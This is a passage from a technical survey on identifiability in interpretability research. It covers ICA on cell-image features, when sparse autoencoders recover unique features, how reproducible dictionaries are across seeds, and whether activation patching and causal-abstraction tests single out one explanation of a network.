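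Nelson and colleagues' last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene has changed the cells, but images also differ between laboratory plates for technical reasons. For each of six genes, Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the genetic change on some plates and tested them on others. Whitening the representation raised the mean AUROC by 0.008 to 0.042, and ICA added a further 0.004 to 0.025. For the gene MTOR, whitening raised the AUROC from 0.663 to 0.690, and ICA raised it to 0.705.

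As a control, they replaced the ICA rotation with a random one. This lowered the AUROC for every gene by 0.023 to 0.043, so the choice of axes mattered. It could matter because the classifiers were built from decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. Rotation would not have affected a linear probe with no penalty on its weights. The information about the genetic change was also more concentrated in a quarter of the coordinates after ICA than after whitening alone. This is good evidence that the ICA axes are useful, but it doesn't establish that any single axis corresponds to a biological process, since the true latent variables are unknown.

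### Which conditions real training meets

Diversity is the easiest of the exact theorem's conditions for a language model to satisfy. Equal predictions are much harder. The usual argument is that two networks with enough capacity, trained to the optimum on unlimited data, would both match the true distribution and therefore each other. Marconato and colleagues point out that networks can't match the true distribution of real text. A softmax gives every token some probability, even though certain sequences never occur, and a fixed width limits which distributions a network can express. Nelson and colleagues require only that there is a unique best approximation and that both networks reach it. But if several approximations were equally good, two networks could have the same loss and make errors on different inputs.

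With finite data, even a perfect optimum constrains the network only on inputs that the data cover. The linear map that relates two networks on ordinary prose may not relate them on prompts unlike anything in training, such as instructions to lie. Developers also normally stop training well before the optimum, so two networks may differ in ways that further training would have removed.

The near-isometry needed for middle layers is the least certain condition. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test, and argue that common techniques, such as weight decay and residual connections, push networks towards it. If these techniques kept every local stretching factor within 10 per cent of 1, the bi-Lipschitz constant would be 1.1/0.9 by the paper's formula. L would then be about 0.22, more than a hundred times too large for a useful bound even in three dimensions. Representations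 may still agree far better than the bound guarantees, as the trained networks above do, but researchers who want to rely on that agreement at a middle layer need to measure it for the models and inputs they are using.

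## When does a sparse autoencoder recover a unique set of features?

Even if two networks agree up to a linear map, that agreement does not determine which directions carry single concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to look for these directions, on the assumption that only a few concepts are active in any one input. They also allow for superposition, in which a layer encodes more concepts than it has dimensions.

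Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe how recovery is supposed to work. Training makes the activations a linear function of the concepts, and sparse coding then separates the concepts. As evidence of linearity, they added an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activation for a picture of both. Ten further examples showed the same pattern in the activations but not in the raw pixels. When there are more concepts than dimensions, though, a linear map always gives some different combinations of concepts the same activation. Recovery is possible only if sparsity rules out all but one of the combinations that share an activation.

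### The dictionary, the codes and the encoder

The input to an SAE is an activation, so in this section x stands for an activation instead of a text. The SAE computes a code z, a list of K numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the activation from it:

z = σ(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

The columns of D are the dictionary entries d₁, …, d_K, usually scaled to length 1, and σ is a function that sets most of the numbers to zero. Training minimises the average of

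‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code and λ sets the price of activity. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers.

A sparse autoencoder can fail to recover a unique set of features in three ways. A different dictionary might do equally well. Even with the dictionary fixed, different codes might reconstruct the same activation. Even if only one code is correct, the encoder might be unable to compute it, because it is little more than a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold.

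Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a fixed dictionary does not guarantee unique codes. Their proof uses a dictionary like this one: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, and also the sum of the last two divided by 1.4. Both codes have two nonzero entries and reconstruct the activation exactly. If (1, 0) stands for truth and (0, 1) for positive sentiment, an interpreter would see those concepts in the first code and two different features in the second. TopK with k = 2 allows either code. The penalty ‖z‖₁ is 2 for the first code and about 1.43 for the second, so it favours the second, simply because that code's directions point closer to (1, 1).

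The encoder can fail to find the code even when the code is unique. For example, if the entries of D are the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), the activation (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two, and no other pair produces it. An encoder that scores each entry by its inner product with the activation gives 1, 1 and 1.2, so TopK wrongly selects the third entry first. With three entries in three dimensions, training could correct this by learning the inverse of D, but a dictionary with more entries than dimensions has no inverse.

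Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello observed this failure in a simulation with 4,096 random concept directions in 768 dimensions. They trained SAEs from different random seeds, matched their dictionary entries, and divided the number of entries active in both runs by the number active in either. For one variant, this overlap was 0.487, but it rose to 0.914 when a slower search algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries. The dictionaries were therefore largely reproducible, and most of the disagreement came from the encoder.

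The form of the encoder also restricts which concepts can have their own entry. Squires and Ravikumar, citing 2025 work by Hindupur and colleagues, note that each type of SAE relies on implicit assumptions about how concepts are distributed. The formulas for two common types illustrate this. In an SAE with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary. If negative, neutral and positive reviews lie in that order along a line, no single ReLU entry can be active on the neutral reviews alone. In a TopK SAE of the form above, doubling x − b doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same entries stay active. If mild and strong praise differ only in how far they lie along one direction, TopK cannot give strong praise its own entry, but ReLU can with a high threshold. TopK also uses the same number of entries for simple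 and complicated inputs.

### How distinct the directions must be

A classical condition for unique codes uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different entries of length 1. If no code has more than k active entries, the codes are unique whenever

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

To see why, suppose two different codes reconstruct the same activation. Their difference v has at most 2k nonzero entries, and Dv = 0. Let vᵢ be the entry with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of Dv with dᵢ gives 0 = vᵢ + Σ vⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ), where the sum runs over the other nonzero entries. There are at most 2k − 1 of these, so the sum is at most (2k − 1)μ|vᵢ| in absolute value. Under the condition, this is less than |vᵢ|, so the sum cannot cancel vᵢ and the two codes must be the same. In the four-direction example, k is 2, so μ would have to be below 1/3, but it is 0.96.

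Practical SAEs are far from meeting the condition for this guarantee. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained SAEs with 4,096 entries and k = 40 on 768-dimensional activations. The guarantee would require a coherence μ below 1/79, or about 0.013. The Welch bound implies that every dictionary of that size has a coherence of at least 0.033, so the condition can hold only for k up to 15.

The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary. A weaker one is the restricted isometry property, which requires the dictionary to roughly preserve the lengths of sparse codes:

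(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

If this holds with δ < 1 for every code with up to 2k active entries, D cannot send the difference between two k-sparse codes to zero unless the codes are equal. Nobody can check every set of 2k entries in a dictionary of thousands. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello therefore require the property only for sets that arise by combining the active entries of two actual activations. For such a set S, they measure the departure from perfect conditioning by

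R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j in S.

This is 0 if the entries are perpendicular and 0.92 for the pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Because the measure depends on the data, a good value on ordinary text doesn't guarantee a good value on prompts that activate unusual combinations.

### Why a larger dictionary may merge concepts

Learning the dictionary also requires concepts to occur in varied combinations. If truth and confidence always appear together in the same proportion, the data contain only a weighted sum of their directions. If they always appear together but the proportion varies, the data span a plane, but many pairs of directions in that plane give equally sparse codes. Theorems therefore assume, at a minimum, that no two concepts always occur together.

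A sparse autoencoder can merge two concepts even if they sometimes occur separately. Suppose a and b are the directions of two concepts, and the activations a, b and a + b are equally frequent.

| Activation | Active entries with {a, b} | Active entries with {a, b, a + b} |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 4/3 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the larger one is sparser. The L1 penalty also favors the larger one. If a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, the average of ‖z‖₁ is 4/3 for the smaller dictionary and (1 + 1 + √2)/3, or about 1.14, for the larger. TopK does not penalize activity, but merging two concepts into one entry frees one of the k places to reduce the error elsewhere. In all these cases, an SAE with room for a third entry does better by adding one for the combination, even though the data contain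 only two concepts.

If the dictionary has only two entries, the result depends on whether the code may contain negative numbers. If negative numbers are not allowed, {a, b} is the only dictionary that works, because b is not a positive combination of a and a + b. If they are allowed, b = (a + b) − a, and the dictionary {a, a + b} uses 4/3 entries on average, the same as {a, b}.

Merging saves far fewer active entries when the amounts vary. If the combined activations have the form αa + βb and α and β vary independently, an entry for a + b reduces the number of active entries only when α and β are equal. Many theorems therefore assume continuously varying amounts. Even then, merging can still lower the ‖z‖₁ penalty. With perpendicular a and b of length 1, α = 2 and β = 1, the extra entry lowers it from 3 to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Many concepts that people name are also either present or absent,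 so their amounts do not vary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, and needs only one active at a time.

### Two recovery theorems with different assumptions

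*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves uniqueness by restricting how often features occur together. In its model, each activation is a sum of at most s features in nonnegative amounts, where s stays constant as the number of features n grows. The features must have nearly perpendicular directions and be reasonably strong when present. For any two features i and j, the fraction of i's occurrences in which j is also present must be far below 1/√n. Any other solution that meets these conditions has the same features up to order, scale and a small error, except that it may split one feature into several.

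The limit on co-occurrence is strict. With 10,000 features, each feature must be present in far fewer than 1 per cent of any other feature's occurrences. "Paris" and "city" would violate this limit, because every mention of Paris is a mention of a city. Truth and common belief would also violate it. In Chen and colleagues' simulation with 256 features, where 1/√n is about 0.06, the proportion of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that value.

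In a second theorem, Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified training algorithm finds every feature within a constant number of steps under certain conditions. These include random Gaussian feature directions, roughly balanced feature frequencies, and outputs so small that the entries train independently of one another. The SAE also needs at least about n^(3/2) entries for n features, or a million for 10,000 features, although far fewer were enough in simulations that let the entries interact.

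Group Bias Adaptation, the algorithm used on a language model, is more elaborate than the one in the theorem. It adjusts each entry's threshold until the entry is active at a chosen frequency. Across three seeds on a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was more consistent than TopK, but an SAE with the ‖z‖₁ penalty was more consistent than both in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only the top 0.3 or 0.05 per cent of about 66,000 entries (roughly 200 or 33), ranked by how strongly or how selectively they were active.

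Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. They analyse an SAE that has no bias terms and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. In one example, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and amounts 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is therefore (0.5, 0.2), and the best SAE returns the amounts 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This reconstructs the activation perfectly but shrinks the second feature and loses the third. A better encoder would not help, because the activation contains only the difference between the second and third amounts.

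If at most one feature is active at a time, no such cancellation can occur. Cui and colleagues prove that in the limit of extreme sparsity the true directions are optimal, and that this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many entries as there are features. But even with 200 independent features that are each absent 99 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of activations contain two or more features.

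The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because they assume different kinds of features. In Cui and colleagues' example, the features point in opposite directions, whereas Chen and colleagues assume nearly perpendicular features, whose small overlaps a threshold can suppress. Testing which assumption better describes a language model would require knowing the model's true features, which are unknown.

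Cui and colleagues also propose a remedy that gives more weight in the loss to dimensions that seem to carry a single feature. It raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 points across the twelve layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The score measures how well a language model can predict an entry's activity from a verbal summary, so a higher score does not show that the entries match the true features.

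### Retraining with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's dictionary depends on its random starting weights. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the entries one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. An entry counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42 per cent of entries were shared. When they trained nine SAEs from different seeds, about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

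The overlap was 30 per cent for an SAE with 131,000 entries trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B. On Pythia-160M, enlarging the dictionary or allowing more active entries reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the ‖z‖₁ penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of entries were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the ‖z‖₁ penalty.

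Some of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other run responded to fragments of words. An entry's clear meaning therefore does not indicate that another run would find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the loss, so different seeds could produce different dictionaries even if a single best one existed.

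Estimates of consistency also depend on the measure. According to Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, and that TopK SAEs are stable when measured by the cosine similarity of their dictionaries. When Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello tested TopK SAEs with 4,096 entries on Pythia-160M, the mean similarity was 0.813. A mean this high is possible even if 30 per cent of the entries have a similarity of only 0.38, provided the rest match perfectly. The overlap of active entries was 0.398, which corresponds to about 23 of the 40 active entries being the same in both runs.

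The unstable entries affect the model's behaviour less than one would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that an entry similar to each one would appear in another run. The stable entries carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model, the SAEs recovered the subspace containing certain features in every run but divided it into entries differently each time. This resembles the rotation problem in ICA, where the data determine a plane but not its axes. It also explains how two SAEs can perform equally well with different entries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that functional behaviour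 does not guarantee reproducible features.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and two SAEs trained on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts an entry from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the entry adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the entry duplicates information already there, and it can replace the corresponding entries in the smaller SAE.

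The larger SAEs contained both new entries and entries that duplicated those in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, entries whose cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and enlarging them did more than split existing features into finer ones. Some of the duplicating entries resembled several entries in the smaller SAE, as a merged "blue square" entry would resemble separate entries for "blue" and "square".

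Leask and colleagues looked for merging directly by training a second SAE on the dictionary entries of the first. This "meta-SAE" broke an entry for Einstein into parts that they could interpret as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Entries of a large SAE therefore need not be basic units. The parts may not be basic either, because the meta-SAE's dictionary also depends on its size and sparsity. Leask and colleagues conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to yield one complete list of indivisible features.

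### Redesigning the autoencoder

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello tried to make retraining more reproducible with three changes. They let codes contain negative numbers, so that a direction and its opposite no longer need separate entries. They added a penalty on R(S), which discourages entries likely to compete from pointing in similar directions. They also replaced the one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times.

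Their theorem covers two SAEs that reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε and satisfy the data-dependent isometry condition. If the active entries also occur in sufficiently varied combinations and amounts, the two dictionaries and their codes agree up to order, sign and an error that shrinks to zero with ε. After the paper was accepted, the researchers began translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and found that their original assumption about varied amounts was too weak. The corrected version excludes on/off concepts because it requires the amounts for each observed set of active entries to spread over a region with positive volume.

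The full redesign reached a nearly perfect overlap of 0.997 on synthetic data with independent random directions. Results on real activations were mixed. Each row in the table adds one change to the row above it. DINOv2 is an image model.

| SAE | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Overlap of active entries, Pythia-160M | Overlap of active entries, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
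| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
| Negative numbers allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Penalty on R(S) | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

On Pythia-160M, allowing negative numbers accounted for the whole improvement. The penalty then lowered the overlap, although it raised the overlap of codes computed by the slower search algorithm from 0.398 to 0.472. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least reproducible codes, so better reconstruction does not imply more reproducible codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. They acknowledge that the SAEs might also be too small to represent the activations well, in which case the theorem would not apply.

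### Learning from differences between activations

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi et al., 2025) changes the training data by using pairs of inputs that differ in few concepts, an idea described earlier. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three of the five concepts that describe them. The autoencoder receives the difference between the two activations, δ = x̃ − x, in which everything the texts share cancels out.

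If activations are linear in the concepts, then δ = Ac, where c lists the changes in the concepts and the columns of A are the directions of those concepts that vary somewhere in the data. The sparse shift autoencoder has a linear encoder r and a linear decoder q, each with an added constant, and minimises

the average of ‖δ − q(r(δ))‖², with an average of at most β nonzero numbers in r(δ).

In practice, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues limit the sum of absolute values instead of the number of nonzero values. Working with differences avoids superposition as long as there are no more varying concepts than dimensions. An ordinary SAE, by contrast, has to represent every concept that appears in the text.

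They prove that, without the limit on nonzero numbers, the changes are identifiable up to an invertible linear map if the concept directions are linearly independent and the changes are diverse enough. With the limit, the changes are identifiable up to order and scale if two further conditions also hold. The changes must vary continuously, and for any two concepts, each must change in at least one pair that leaves the other unchanged. Three concepts can meet the second condition even if every pair changes two of them, as long as all three combinations occur. The second condition fails if sentiment changes only in pairs where truth changes too, even if truth sometimes changes alone. A sentiment direction with some of the truth direction mixed in would then give codes that are just as sparse as the correct ones.

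The guarantee assumes that β equals the true average number of changed concepts and that the autoencoder has exactly one entry for each varying concept. A researcher with unlabelled pairs knows neither number, but Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues report that identifiability remains reasonable when the autoencoder has too many entries. The continuity condition again excludes concepts that are either on or off. For these concepts, an entry that merges two changes can be sparser.

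### What a non-unique dictionary is useful for

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This advice works well when the researcher can check the result without relying on the dictionary. For example, an SAE entry led Kantamneni and colleagues to a punctuation shortcut, but ordinary logistic regression revealed it too, so it did not matter whether another seed would have produced that entry. An SAE can also suggest what distinguishes two collections of text, or supply a candidate classifier to test on labelled examples. If Gerasimov and colleagues' results hold more widely, researchers can also make claims about a subspace that reappears across runs, without naming its individual axes.

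The reply doesn't support claims about the complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that enumerating every feature might let researchers verify that a model will never lie. A dictionary with no entry for deception would be weak evidence that the model never lies, since another seed or a larger dictionary might well contain one. The number of entries about a topic is also weak evidence of how many concepts the model has for it, because that number depends on how the SAE split and merged them.

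Squires and Ravikumar point out that if two SAEs extract different concepts from the same activations, the same intended change to a concept will change the activations differently depending on which SAE is used. A researcher who wants to edit a model by steering with an entry from any SAE's dictionary therefore needs evidence about what that entry's direction does, even if the entry is a useful description.

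## Do interventions single out one explanation?

Researchers test what a direction does by changing an activation while the model runs and observing how the output changes. These interventions have their own identifiability problem, because several incompatible explanations can predict the same results. Many researchers still treat them as the decisive test of an interpretation, since a probe or a dictionary entry shows only what the activations contain.

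### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the same component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location. The prompt that supplies the activation is called the source, and the one that receives it is called the base.

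A patch can also replace only part of an activation. For a direction v of length 1,

a_patched = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base)v.

This gives the base the source's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was.

Causal abstraction uses such swaps to test a whole algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a proposed algorithm for two-digit addition that adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if their sum exceeds 9, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. Take 27 + 64 as the base, with a carry of 1, and 18 + 11 as the source, with a carry of 0. Putting the source's carry into the base calculation changes the answer from 91 to 81. The researcher then runs the network on both inputs and copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry from the source run into the base run. The algorithm passes this test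 if the network also answers 81, which is not the correct sum for either input.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. For n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ 1[network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap],

where the sum runs over all pairs and each agreement counts as 1. Researchers usually estimate it from a sample. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions whose swaps match the algorithm. In general, it learns an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates and applies φ⁻¹ to return to the original ones.

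A successful swap shows that changing these activations changes the output as predicted on the tested pairs. *PLOT* (2026) adds that a high IIA does not by itself show that the algorithm and the network match exactly. Two-digit addition alone has 8,100 inputs and about 66 million pairs, and writing the same sums in words would add more. Even testing more pairs would not necessarily single out one explanation, because different explanations can agree on every pair.

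### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to enumerate candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation consists of an algorithm made of logic gates and a location in the network for each gate. Several algorithms compute XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same result but use different intermediate gates.

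The researchers tested two search strategies. "Where-then-what" first looks for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that still computes XOR when everything else is removed. It then assigns each neuron in it a gate consistent with the neuron's activations. "What-then-where" starts from an algorithm and looks for groups of neurons whose swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

| What the search has to determine | Criterion | Candidates that passed |
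|---|---|---|
| The circuit | It computes XOR without error on its own | 85 |
| The gates in a given circuit | They are consistent with the activations | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | IIA of 1 | Both of the two tried |
| The location of the algorithm | IIA of 1 | 159 mappings for the two algorithms together |

The circuits alone yield 45,543 interpretations. The criteria do exclude some candidates. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and found perfect mappings for only four. But the algorithm is still undetermined when four formulas fit, and that network also had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations.

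One neuron in the second network shows how these numbers arise. With a cutoff of −0.003 between 0 and 1, the neuron is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. With a cutoff of 0.321, it is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. Its activation evidently falls into three ranges, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. Both labels therefore simplify the same three-way distinction, and some of the thousands of interpretations differ less than their number suggests. The two labels are still not equivalent, because replacing the neuron's value for the inputs (0, 0) with its value for (0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0 under the NOR label but leaves it at 1 under the NAND label.

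As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. The larger figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

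These results do not show how many explanations a language model would have. Language models are much larger than these networks, which suggests more explanations, but they also learn many more tasks, which suggests fewer. As a partial check, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They examined its last layers, which had only three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

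### How a patch can create a new pathway

A patch can also produce the predicted output through a route the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that returns its input. It turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x), then computes its output as twice the second coordinate plus the third. The first coordinate does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is the same for every input but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries the input to the output. The table shows the results for a base input of 3 and a source input of 5.

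| What is copied from the source | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Second coordinate | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Third coordinate | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as copying the third coordinate, although neither of the two coordinates it combines has an effect alone. The inputs differ in the first coordinate, and the patch spreads this difference equally over the first two. The second coordinate becomes 1, a value it never takes in normal operation, and adds 2 to the output.

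Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts name two people, repeat one of the names as the giver of something, and stop before naming the recipient. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over some milk, the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They used DAS on one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block within a transformer layer, to find a direction for the order of the names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole block increased it by 8 per cent.

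To diagnose the problem, they removed the part of the direction that the block's output ignores. The effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent, so most of it depended on a component that could not influence the output by itself. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running sum of all the blocks' outputs. Its effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent in the same test, which supports the view that the model uses this direction.

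According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation need not be perpendicular to the directions that do not affect later computations, so a patch that uses those directions can still be faithful. In this MLP, at least 2,304 of 3,072 dimensions do not affect the output, so a random direction has on average at least three quarters of its squared length in them. Finding such a component in a patch is therefore not evidence of an illusion, but it is better evidence if removing the component eliminates most of the patch's effect.

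Wu and colleagues also argued that DAS explanations remain useful for predicting and controlling a model, which is a separate question from whether they are unique. The toy network also supports their side. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, and turns the other two into an ignored and a dormant direction. Calling one direction faithful therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, which the network's behaviour does not determine. In a transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, so the architecture gives some reason to prefer one description.

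### Comparing part of an activation with the whole

A later safeguard compares a learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, begin with a puzzle from published benchmarks, where copying one learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which gives the score's sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, patching along a unit direction d has the effect

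(w·d)(d·Δ),

while patching everything has the effect w·Δ. The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others, taken together, push the output back.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching only the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The change in input alters only the activation's first coordinate, but patching the halfway direction also alters the second, which also affects the output. Training that rewards larger effects will therefore favor the halfway direction over (1, 0), the direction in which the activation changes.

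Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS at 18,221 places in six language models with up to a billion parameters. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of them. When they trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect, it came close, so the excess came largely from the training objective. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the whole activation's effect beside the learned direction's. If only the learned direction has an effect, the result does not show that the network uses that place.

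This comparison would have raised doubts about the MLP direction in GPT-2, but it cannot identify the right direction. In the toy network, the illusory patch passes because it gives 5, the same output as copying the whole activation. In GPT-2, copying the whole residual stream reduced the preference by 123.6 per cent, and patching only the direction with better supporting evidence reduced it even more, by 140.7 per cent. The comparison also requires inputs that differ only in the variable of interest. In the addition example, copying everything that distinguishes 18 + 11 from 27 + 64 should give 29, whereas swapping the carry alone should give 81.

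### How flexible alignment maps fit any algorithm

So far the patches have used straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without further restrictions on the map, the test rules out almost nothing. Under five assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm for the same task so that the two agree perfectly on swaps between inputs.

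Two of the assumptions explain why. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer, and every possible output must be obtainable from some activation at each layer. The map can then work like a lookup table, using the activation to identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and store it in a coordinate. After a swap, φ⁻¹ selects an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only provides activations that can be told apart. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it already solves the task.

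In experiments, Sutter, Minder and colleagues found good alignments even without the last assumption. They used a version of the task with Mary and John, and an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. Of the Pythia language models they tested, only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. But nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and reached an IIA of 100 per cent on randomly initialised ones. The researchers measured IIA on held-out pairs, so the maps had not just memorised the training pairs.

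Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test more informative. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear map reached nearly perfect agreement at every stage of training, including before training began. A linear map reached nearly perfect agreement only once the model was fully trained, and its score followed a similar trend to the model's accuracy. The linear test could therefore distinguish a model that had learned the task from one that had not. But it assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, and there is evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. A failed linear test might mean either that the variable is absent or that this assumption is wrong.

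Even a linear map can align a model with an algorithm that the model does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a rule under which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". Following this rule would not help a model predict English. Yet they aligned the rule with Pythia-1B by rotating the activations and applying an invertible linear map to only two of the new coordinates. One direction in the model distinguishes male from female subjects, and another influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. The alignment map links these directions, so intervening to swap the gender changes the verb. Unlike the toy network, Pythia-1B may use both directions for other purposes.

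They prove that such a linear map exists whenever the gap between the two groups of inputs along the first direction is large enough relative to the spread within each group and the distance needed to change the output along the second direction. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, rotations alone had weaker effects and did not consistently align the false rule.

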